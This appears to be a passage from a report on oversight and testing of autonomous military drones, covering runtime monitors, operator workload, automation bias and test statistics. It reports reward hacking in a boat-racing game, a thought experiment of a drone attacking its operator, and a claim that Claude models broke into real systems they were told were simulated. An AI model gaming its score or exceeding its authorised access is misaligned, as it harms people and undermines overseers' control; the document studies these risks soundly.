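A permitted area and a time window are much easier to check than a probability. The drone needs a good position estimate to check the area, but only a clock to check the time. The time window also limits distance. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and must land within ten minutes cannot get more than 12 km from its launch point without a tailwind, even if its navigation fails completely.

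Designers also have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses its link. It might return to base, circle, land or continue. A quadcopter can hover or land in a small space, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so the closest it can come to stopping is to circle until the link returns or the fuel runs low. Huang and colleagues rely on an emergency stop in their risk-budget work. This suits the truck they tested it on, but it assumes that a stationary vehicle is safe, which is often untrue near a front line.

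Even a simple rule, such as returning when the link is lost, can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault stopped it from returning as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

Jamming also lets the enemy choose when the lost-link rule takes effect. A jammer can end the mission if the rule sends the drone home. If the rule instead gives the drone more freedom, a jammer can increase its authority when nobody can correct it. The fictional ambulance that Hepworth and colleagues describe follows the second kind of rule, exceeding its limit on journey time after its request goes unanswered. For an armed drone, a sensible compromise would be to allow more freedom over the route when the link fails, but not over targets.

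### A monitor that can take over

Runtime assurance enforces limits on software that is too complicated to check fully. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A main controller, which may be a person or a neural network, issues a command. A simple monitor lets the command through if the vehicle will still be able to stay safe afterwards. If not, a backup controller takes over. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without proving anything about the main controller, and they don't need to repeat that work when someone updates the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because runtime assurance is only meant to add to that confidence.

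The monitor has to act before the drone reaches a limit, while there is still room to stop. If a drone can decelerate at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from a boundary, its highest safe speed towards the boundary is √(2*ad*). With braking of 5 m/s² and a boundary 30 m ahead, that is about 17 m/s, and allowing for reaction time lowers it further.

The best-known working case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. The pilot is the main controller. The system predicts the path the jet would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the jet is clear. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The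 aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and so has an interest in its success, but when a pilot passes out and wakes up in a climbing jet, that is fairly strong evidence that it works.

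Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can override it or turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers therefore delayed the recovery as long as they could. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

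Much of this would transfer to a drone, but the off switch would be harder to transfer. A pilot can tell when the system has made a mistake and overrule it, but a drone without a link has no one to do so. If the drone's main software could turn the monitor off instead, the monitor would give little protection.

Avoiding the ground is also an unusually suitable task for a monitor, because pilots almost never want to hit a hillside, and altitude, speed and a terrain map are enough to predict a collision. The designers of an attack drone that dives into its target would have to disable such a rule just before impact. A better rule for that moment would be "do not hit the wrong thing". The backup action is simple, since the drone can turn away, but the monitor would have to rely on target recognition software, a weakness it would share with BAE's fixed rules.

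### Whether the order still makes sense

A monitor can check more than immediate safety if designers write the mission as a list of conditions. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this on simulated cars in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They gave the cars faulty commands that were safe at the time but would make a car miss a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or run out of fuel. They tested each method in 108 runs.

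| Monitor | Runs in which it detected the fault | Missions completed | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| **Vehicle safety only (Simplex)** | 0% | 44% | 1 |
| **Mission rules, present moment only** | 41% | 44% | 30 |
| **Vehicle safety and mission rules, looking ahead** | 59% | 73% | 5 |

The ordinary safety monitor detected none of these faults, because the cars were not about to crash. Checking only whether a mission rule was currently broken did not help either, because by then it was often too late to recover. Predicting whether a rule would be broken worked much better, but over a quarter of the missions still failed.

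Even the best of these monitors only compares the car's progress with a list. It cannot check whether the commander would still want the items on it. Suppose an officer orders a drone to destroy a bridge by 14:00 to stop an enemy column. At 13:20 the column surrenders, and a convoy of ambulances needs the bridge. The drone is inside its permitted area, below its speed limit and ahead of its deadline, so it passes every check and attacks the bridge.

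Short time windows reduce this problem, because less can change in ten minutes than in ten hours, but they don't solve it. Designers can also list events that cancel the order, such as a radio signal from friendly troops, but the list will contain only events they thought of, and jamming may block the signal. A general-purpose model might recognize the ambulances and infer what they mean. But if the monitor relied on that model to decide when to override the drone, it would no longer be simple enough to check. Testing has to establish how far such limits can be proved before a drone flies.

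### When the stated goal is not the intended one

A drone can also go wrong because people stated its goal badly. In reinforcement learning, software learns to raise a score that is meant to express what someone wants. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described training software on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The software found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. The boat caught fire, struck other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

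The software was working properly. It had learned what the score rewarded, but the score did not measure how well it raced. A reconnaissance drone could go wrong in the same way if its designers scored it on the area it photographed per hour. It would score highest by flying over open fields and avoiding slow searches of woodland, where most of the hidden vehicles might be.

Such a mistake matters more as a drone gains more freedom to change its plan. If the drone may only choose among three approved routes, the most a bad score can do is make it pick the worst one. If it may also choose targets, a bad score affects what it attacks.

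A hypothetical story that spread in 2023 takes this idea to an extreme. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that was trained with rewards for destroying missile sites, although a person could forbid each attack. In the version Willison (2023) quotes from the conference report, the software treated those refusals as interference and attacked its operator. Hamilton then said he "mis-spoke". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it.

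The story is therefore a thought experiment, not evidence of how any drone behaves. It shows how a scoring system can penalize a drone for obeying if it counts a forbidden attack as a missed opportunity. The story also has a gap, because the drone needs permission to attack a missile site but apparently not to attack a person. A lock that required approval for every use of a weapon would have blocked both attacks.

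Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly in four cybersecurity tests, breaking into real systems that they had been told were simulated.

### The cost of too little freedom

Giving every drone the least freedom to change its plan also has drawbacks. A drone that hovers while it waits for an operator's answer is easier to shoot down, and one that circles may run out of fuel. If a drone turns back at the first obstacle, someone may have to send another drone, or a soldier, to do the job. The reconnaissance drones that crashed over North Vietnam when their data links failed had no freedom to change their plans to avoid crashing.

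Gaiewski and colleagues used a simulation to measure the benefit of changing a plan after losses. When three drones each surveyed part of the map and stuck to their assignments, they had a 68 per cent chance of returning a complete survey. When survivors could go out again on the lost drones' routes, the chance rose to 98 per cent. The plan changed at the base, not in the air, and the simulation assumed that an enemy would not start watching the repeated routes. The result is still good evidence that rigid plans cause avoidable mission failures, but it doesn't show that drones should revise the plans themselves.

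A trial could measure the problems caused by too much and too little freedom in the same flights. An independent team would fly identical unarmed drones on identical missions and vary only their permissions. Some drones would have to stop and ask, some could choose from a list, and some could re-plan freely. Another group could select mock targets, and a camera would record what they would have attacked. The team would cut the link at random moments and stage surprises, including some where a commander would want the drone to carry on, such as a blocked valley, and some where the commander would want it to stop, such as friendly troops reaching the target first.

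Officers who did not know each drone's permissions would then review its flight with all the facts and say whether they would have approved what it did. The organisers would have to keep the results for the two kinds of surprise separate. Otherwise they could make either setting look better by staging more of the surprises that suit it.

The team should count abandoned missions, lost drones and unapproved acts separately, and record who would have been harmed. Before the flights, commanders should state how many abandoned missions they would accept to prevent one unapproved act. They might accept two or three for a drone carrying blood to a field hospital, but thousands for an armed drone over a town.

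## Whether less operator contact gives better results

A drone that can re-plan its own route needs its operator less often. Software may also steer the last stretch of an attack better than a person with a poor radio link, which could free that person to supervise several drones. The evidence that software steers better is fairly good, but it is much less clear that one person supervising many drones can catch their mistakes.

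### What changed in Ukraine

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small attack drones flown by hand succeed on about 10 to 15 per cent of missions, and on only 30 to 50 per cent even with highly skilled pilots. Autonomous navigation raises the overall rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so units that used to send eight or nine drones at a target often need only one or two. Training is also shorter, taking a day or less.

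The drone counts are consistent with the success rates. At a 12 per cent success rate, a unit needs about eight drones on average for each hit (1 ÷ 0.12), and at 75 per cent it needs 1.3. The difference is larger for a commander who wants to be 90 per cent sure of a hit, who needs about 18 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher one. Using fewer drones can easily save enough to cover the cost of the guidance modules. If a drone costs $500 (an invented price) and a module $300, then, rounding the averages up to whole drones, nine plain drones cost $4,500 and two guided ones cost $1,600.

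All of CSIS's figures come from interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the success rates, which supports them, but some of these people sell the equipment, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Units may save guided drones for easier or more visible targets. "Success" is also loosely defined and need not mean hitting a tank's weakest point. Skilled pilots gain much less than beginners, with their success rate rising from 40 to 75 per cent, slightly less than double.

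Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, gives a similar number in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. He says munitions that use the company's Hivemind software have a strike rate of 75 per cent or higher in real conflicts. This is a manufacturer's figure, and a success rate alone does not show how much the software contributed.

In most of the Ukrainian cases, a person still chose the target. With the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, the pilot flies to the area, finds the target on the video and locks on to it. Software then flies the final approach, and the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works. The results are therefore good evidence that independence helps at the act stage, but no evidence that a drone does better when it also decides what to attack.

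Less contact during the flight does not always mean less human work. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, told CSIS that analysts the operator never meets prepare a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. Routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

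### How many drones one person can supervise

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can handle the *fan-out*. The usual estimate is

FO = NT/IT + 1

where NT is the time a drone can be left alone before its work suffers, and IT is the time each intervention takes. Suppose a drone can manage for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. Once the operator has helped it, there are 120 seconds to spend on others, enough for six of them. Adding the first drone makes seven.

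Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, is often lower. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. By the formula, people spent about 60 per cent of their time on each robot that could not plan and 43 per cent on each one that could, so planning helped, but one person still could not run three robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots on a search. The benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood thought this limit depended heavily on the task.

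The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the drones need help one after another and that the operator never rests. Real requests bunch together, so the times in the table have the same averages but vary at random (following an exponential distribution). The operator still helps one drone at a time.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Chance that a drone has to wait | Average wait |
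|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 53% | 41% | 11 s |
| **7** | 81% | 74% | 32 s |
| **10** | 96% | 92% | 69 s |

With seven drones, the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time, but three in four requests still have to wait. If a wait of more than about ten seconds is dangerous, the practical limit is closer to four drones than seven.

A low average workload can be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from tests of a single robot that one person could look after ten, spending between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of their time on interventions, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long waiting times could be.

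An enemy can also cause the bunching by jamming satellite signals. If all seven drones then need help at once, the last one waits two minutes and flies 3 km in that time at 25 m/s. Operators also need a moment to remember what each drone was doing. If that adds 10 seconds to every intervention, the fan-out in the example falls from seven to five.

A more basic problem is that the formula counts only the interventions somebody makes. A drone that confidently mistakes a tractor for a tank will not request help. Long gaps between requests may mean that the drone is working well, or that nobody has noticed its errors.

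### One commander, a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence on larger groups comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at US Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023) studied one team's swarm commander, who directed a mixed group of about 100 vehicles in the final exercise. They estimated the commander's workload from five components, using physiological sensors and other measures. According to Oregon State University, commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes in every exercise.

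The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that each overload lasted only a few minutes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team tried to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

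The commander could direct a hundred vehicles, far more than a fan-out of seven, by not managing them one at a time. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. If choosing a play takes 20 seconds and sends out 25 vehicles, each vehicle takes less than a second of the commander's time.

This is convincing evidence that a trained person can direct a large group, but weak evidence about oversight. With less than a second per vehicle, an operator can send it somewhere but can't check what it has found. A few minutes of operator overload may not matter during a search of a mock town, but an armed drone can lock on and strike in much less time.

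### Formations and real coordination

Many displays of "swarms" are scripted. In a drone light show, each aircraft follows a path that software worked out beforehand, and if one fails, it leaves a hole in the picture. Drones that coordinate respond to one another, so if one is lost, the rest divide up its work. A tester can tell the difference by removing a drone or moving the target and seeing whether the drones still flying change what they do.

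One OFFSET system did coordinate in this sense. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), a person uses a tablet to mark the areas that matter most. Each drone keeps comparing where the group has spent its time with where the person wants it spent, and moves to reduce the difference. The drones share information by radio. If they lose contact, for example because an enemy jams the radio, each can still search by itself, but less efficiently.

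Recent designs are more elaborate but have had little testing. *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm with three linked decision cycles: one among the drones, one on regional computers and one in a data centre that combines everything. In 10,000 simulations, 15 drones searched for moving targets in a square 100 m across. The swarm found targets faster and more often than drones using only their own sensors, but much of its advantage came from the data centre's wider view, which jamming could cut off.

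CSIS found only small battlefield experiments with swarms up to the end of 2024, and none in which the drones communicated, decided and adapted together. The three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when to strike, and Russia's visually marked V2U drones, suggest some progress since, though neither example comes close to a hundred vehicles.

Coordinated drones need fewer commands from a person, but a bigger group is still harder to watch. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested this online with 34 people in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours and had to name the colour of the one that vanished partway through. Changing the size of the swarm by two or four between clips made little difference to accuracy. When it grew by eight or more, participants were less accurate than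 people who had already been watching a swarm of that size.

The participants were not drone operators, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring. Still, the result is relevant to the common plan of handing one supervisor's drones to another when the first is busy or hurt. The second supervisor would suddenly have many more drones to monitor just when something had gone wrong.

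### Why supervisors miss mistakes

People who watch a machine instead of operating it tend to lose track of what it is doing, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes the problem to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust, and adds that a person can typically keep track of only about seven things at once. It proposes letting operators both set the goal for a whole group and control individual robots. The same team had earlier found that this improved an operator's performance.

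Boredom makes the problem worse. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for rare double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Watching a machine becomes duller as the machine improves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had been testing the company's Autopilot in 2016. McNeill had grown so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

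Flying skills also fade without practice, and airline pilots get less practice at difficult flying because the autopilot does most of it. A soldier who learned to use a guided drone in half a day may never have learned to fly it by hand. That soldier can cancel an attack but probably can't take over and complete it.

Supervisors can also trust a machine too much. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified two coalition aircraft in Iraq, and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita blame Army guidance that favoured the automatic mode, and training that relied on drills more than judgement. But some of the Patriot errors that year happened in the semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, and the person did. That mode was level 5 on Sheridan's scale, and in those cases it gave no more protection than level 6 would have.

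### The USS Vincennes

The evidence is mostly against treating the Vincennes as another case of too much trust, though people often cite it as one. On 3 July 1988 this US cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking and attacking aircraft. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire on the approaching plane.

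*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, traces the errors. An operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the same airfield, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. Then the computer switched the airliner to another ship's track number and gave the airliner's old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly reported that the Navy jet was descending, but the airliner was climbing.

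The track numbers may not be the whole explanation. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, describes the mix-up as a possible cause, and the official inquiry could not fully explain why the crew believed the plane was descending.

According to the Stanley Center, Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much to object. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts this, finding that the crew had correct information on their screens but believed something else. In endorsing it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate and that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The inquiry's version is more credible on this point because it could check the ship's recorded data.

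There was some misplaced trust on another ship, the frigate Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the plane climbing steadily with no sign of a fighter's radar and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not pass his judgement on.

A human decision-maker with accurate data and a few minutes to decide can still make a serious mistake. Crowe suggested that the displays should have let the captain separate crucial information from the rest, and that the large screen might have shown simply whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending".

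### The gun system in Baghdad

A near miss in Baghdad is less well documented. The US Army installed automatic guns there, known as C-RAM, to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. P. W. Singer, an American scholar of military robotics, wrote in *Wired for War* (2009) that one of these systems mistook a US helicopter for a target. Nobody was hurt, but it is unclear what stopped the gun. The incident is an argument for keeping the operator's veto only if an operator stopped it, rather than a fixed safety rule or luck.

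Singer's description of the operator's position is more useful. Operators could override the gun, but they had about half a second to do it, and few were willing to go against its decision.

### Experiments on machine advice

Half a second is too short for anyone to think, but two groups of researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice about targets when they have more time.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a mock drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them at the start that it could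 make mistakes, but its advice was random.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct at first** | 72% | 65% |
| **Changed their answer when the robot disagreed** | 58% | 67% |
| **Correct after the robot disagreed** | 54% | 41% |

After a disagreement with the robot, the online group's answers were less accurate than chance. Making the robot less human hardly helped. People still changed their minds 65 per cent of the time when it was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

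Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was nothing like real military targeting, and their participants had no military training. The task also tested participants' memory, because the evidence was no longer on the screen when they answered. Nobody told them whether they had been right, and on average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and got a very different result. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 university-educated young people from the public survey in *Bending the Automation Bias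 Curve* (2023).

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These rates understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, and estimated the chance of following it at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

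Both groups had the opposite fault to a much greater degree. They rejected correct AI advice in about 44 and 45 per cent of trials. Training may have made the cadets less gullible, but it did not make them any better at accepting help. (Some of them may simply have been sure of their first answer.)

The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with what people could check than with whether they were soldiers or civilians. Even members of the public rarely followed bad advice in the aircraft test, and in the trials analysed, the features they needed were visible on the screen. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. A drone supervisor with a clear picture can check the system's advice much as the cadets could, but one who sees a blurred image with a red box marked "tank" is closer to Holbrook's participants and will probably accept the label.

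### Whether a veto can work in time

The argument that a human veto gives no real control has two parts. The first is that people may have too little time to use it, as with the half second in Baghdad. The second is that people rely on the machine's judgement instead of their own even when they have time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* stresses this second danger.

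The need for speed is a stronger argument against operator control for some weapons than for others. A gun that defends a base against mortar shells has to fire within seconds, but a small attack drone is slower. If it locks on at 1 km, the average recognition range that CSIS reports, and flies at 25 m/s, it takes 40 seconds to arrive. A jammer near the target may cut the link for the last 300 m, or 12 seconds, and a video delay may take up another three. That leaves 25 seconds, which is enough for one person watching one drone to look at the picture and call off the attack. If three drones lock on together, the supervisor has about eight seconds for each, roughly as long as the cadets had to answer a much simpler question.

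An operator can therefore veto the actions of one drone while the link works, but it is doubtful that they can do so for several drones, and they cannot do so at all when the link is down. Plans that rely on one person to supervise many drones under jamming face both problems.

Defenders of human control reply that design can change much of this. A display can show the two or three facts that would change the decision, as Crowe wanted. It can also ask for the supervisor's opinion before showing the software's, or show the software's opinion only on request. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both methods, though the experiment they cite for such measures was about planning healthy meals. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) wants training that gives soldiers "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt", and wants the software tested in conditions that were not part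 of its own training. AI and defence companies helped fund that report, but the cadets' reluctance to take good advice supports its point about doubt.

These measures have to come early, because a supervisor cannot add a better camera or a slower approach during an attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so the government should examine them before it signs a contract.

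People can also exercise judgement before launch, which is the idea behind "Meaningful Human Command". A commander who bars an automatic gun from firing into a corridor used by friendly helicopters does not need anyone to react in half a second. Such limits work well for foreseeable dangers. They would not have saved Flight 655, which was inside a published air corridor that the ship's crew knew about. The captain gave this little weight because the plane was three or four miles off the centre line.

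Designers also have to choose what a drone does when its supervisor does not answer. When the supervisor is overloaded, a drone that needs approval misses chances to attack, while one that proceeds unless someone objects carries out some wrong attacks. The second arrangement produces better strike figures, and both the gain and the number of attacks nobody has checked grow with the number of drones per person. An army might reasonably accept that over a front line with no civilians. Over a road that civilians use, the number of drones one person supervises should depend on how many attacks that person can check, which is likely to be far fewer than the number of drones they can send.

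## Whether such drones can be tested before use

An army needs to know how often a drone makes dangerous mistakes before deciding how many drones one person may supervise, or what a drone may do without its communications link. This is harder to find out when drones need less operator input, work in harder environments or have more freedom to change plans, and these effects multiply.

An adaptable drone has to work in more kinds of surroundings. If testers vary six conditions (such as light, weather, terrain, jamming, type of target and number of civilians nearby) and use four settings for each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. An assertive drone can also take different paths through the same conditions. If it can choose among three options at five points in its mission, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible paths for each combination, or nearly a million cases in total.

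When a drone operates on its own, there is no operator who could correct its mistakes. If the software makes a dangerous mistake on one flight in 100 and an attentive operator catches nine in ten of them, harm follows on about one flight in 1,000. Without the operator, the software has to make dangerous mistakes a tenth as often to be equally safe, and testers need about ten times as many flights to show that it does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the operator's absence as a key challenge, because the machine must run the whole OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) itself. Responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who design, develop and test the drone.

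The guidebook also warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too vague to test. For example, testers cannot judge whether a drone meets the requirement to "avoid undue risk to civilians" until someone specifies how close to a person it may strike, and how often.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Testers can use a run of successful trials to calculate an upper bound on a drone's failure rate. If the drone fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A higher failure rate would make a run without failures even less likely, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound.

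The table gives the approximate number of trials it takes to show that the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

At ten flights a day, 3,000 flights take 300 days. Even a drone that fails once in 2,000 flights on average, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. Testers also have to fix their plan in advance. If they plan to stop at 3,000 flights but extend the test to 4,700 whenever one flight fails, a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about an 8 per cent chance of passing instead of 5.

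The trials must also be independent. The F-16's Auto GCAS made its 1,670 faultless recoveries on only 103 flights. If every recovery counts as a separate trial, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 560. If recoveries on the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, because they share an aircraft, weather and terrain, the bound could be as weak as 1 in 34.

### Why the result covers only conditions like those tested

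Suppose a drone fails once in 10,000 flights in clear weather but once in ten over snow. It would probably complete 3,000 test flights in clear weather without a failure. If a fifth of its wartime flights were over snow, it would fail on about 2 per cent of all its wartime flights, twenty times the rate that the tests appeared to rule out. More test flights in clear weather would not reveal the problem.

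Testers can reduce this error by matching the mix of conditions they expect in use, but an enemy will change the mix on purpose. For example, a paint pattern that confuses the recognition software might appear on only one truck in 10,000. Testers who examined 3,000 random trucks would probably never see it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every truck, and a failure once too rare to measure would happen nearly every time. Russia may have been trying to do this with its striped trucks. The drone's failure rate in past trials would then be a poor guide to its future failure rate. It is more useful to know how hard it is for an enemy to find and exploit a weakness.

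This objection is stronger for some drones than for others. A drone that carries medical supplies along one route in daylight flies in few different conditions, and testers could reasonably cover most of them. A drone that hunts for vehicles across a region faces far more, and the enemy has a strong reason to create new ones.

### Simulation and the difference from real flight

Simulators can run thousands of trials at low cost. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that developers train and test combat software in simulation because data from real aircraft is scarce, expensive and often classified. The more accurately the simulator reproduces real equipment, the more of that training remains useful in flight.

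A million simulated flights without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in a million, but only for simulated flights. If the simulator draws smoke as an even grey haze, the flights don't test how the drone handles patchy smoke. An official working on the X-62A, the AI-flown F-16, told the Air Force Research Laboratory that it was "critical" to test the software in real flight and check how the results differed from the simulator's.

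Real flights can also test the simulator. Testers can use the simulator to predict the results of a few hundred flights, including some in conditions its developers did not use to tune it, and then carry out those flights. If it predicts five failures and twenty occur, nobody should rely on its other predictions.

This check is hardest for enemy equipment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing (DOT&E), warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E also wants the Pentagon to invest in a credible simulated range for autonomous systems, so it evidently considers the present ones inadequate.

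### Searching for failures

Random trials spend most of their time on easy cases, so testers also go looking for failures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI and autonomous systems, names several methods:

- *Fuzz testing* feeds the software large numbers of strange or corrupted inputs.
- *Differential testing* gives two programs the same input and looks for cases where their answers differ.
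- *Combinatorial testing* covers every pair of settings instead of every full combination. About 20 flights could cover every pair in the example with 4,096 combinations, but they could miss a failure that needs smoke, low sun and a certain type of truck all at once.

The Pentagon's guidebook adds a search for boundaries where performance changes. Suppose a recogniser identifies a truck at 300 m but not at 1 km. Testers can try the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After seven runs they will know the distance at which recognition fails to within about 6 m. Commanders can then, for example, forbid attacks from farther away.

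These searches do not measure how often a drone will fail in use. If testers find 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the drone will not necessarily fail on 4 per cent of its missions, because the testers chose difficult runs. If they find no failures, the drone may be robust or the search may have been poor.

The manual also requires a set of test data that developers never see, with both new and familiar examples. This is meant to keep developers from tuning the software to the test, even unintentionally. But the manual will not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI until procedures for testing them mature. Reinforcement learning trained the racing drones that beat human champions, and large generative models might one day weigh context on board drones.

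### Staged release and monitoring in service

Testers can limit the damage from unforeseen failures by starting in safe conditions. The Air Force describes this approach for the X-62A in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The team flew defensive manoeuvres first and only later let the AI fly nose-to-nose against a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. An attack drone might similarly begin unarmed on an empty range, then face jamming and mock targets, and first carry a weapon somewhere without civilians.

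The hardest stage of testing usually gets the fewest flights. If a programme completes 2,900 easy flights and 100 hard ones without a failure, it can truthfully report 3,000 failure-free flights, but the 100 hard flights rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent in hard conditions.

Testing can continue once troops have the drone, and the manual requires it to. However, a one-way attack drone destroys its own records, and a jammed drone cannot transmit any. If an army launches 1,000 drones and the 400 that send back data show no faults, the other 600 may have hit their targets, met enemy fire or attacked the wrong thing. An army could learn more by sending separate camera drones to film a random sample of attacks, including those it expects to go badly.

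### Software that changes after the test

The X-62A is the best-documented example of frequent updates. In December 2022, developers loaded AI software into the jet and flew it several times within a few days (DARPA, 2023). Less than a year later, the jet was flying against a human pilot. Kohler reports that developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

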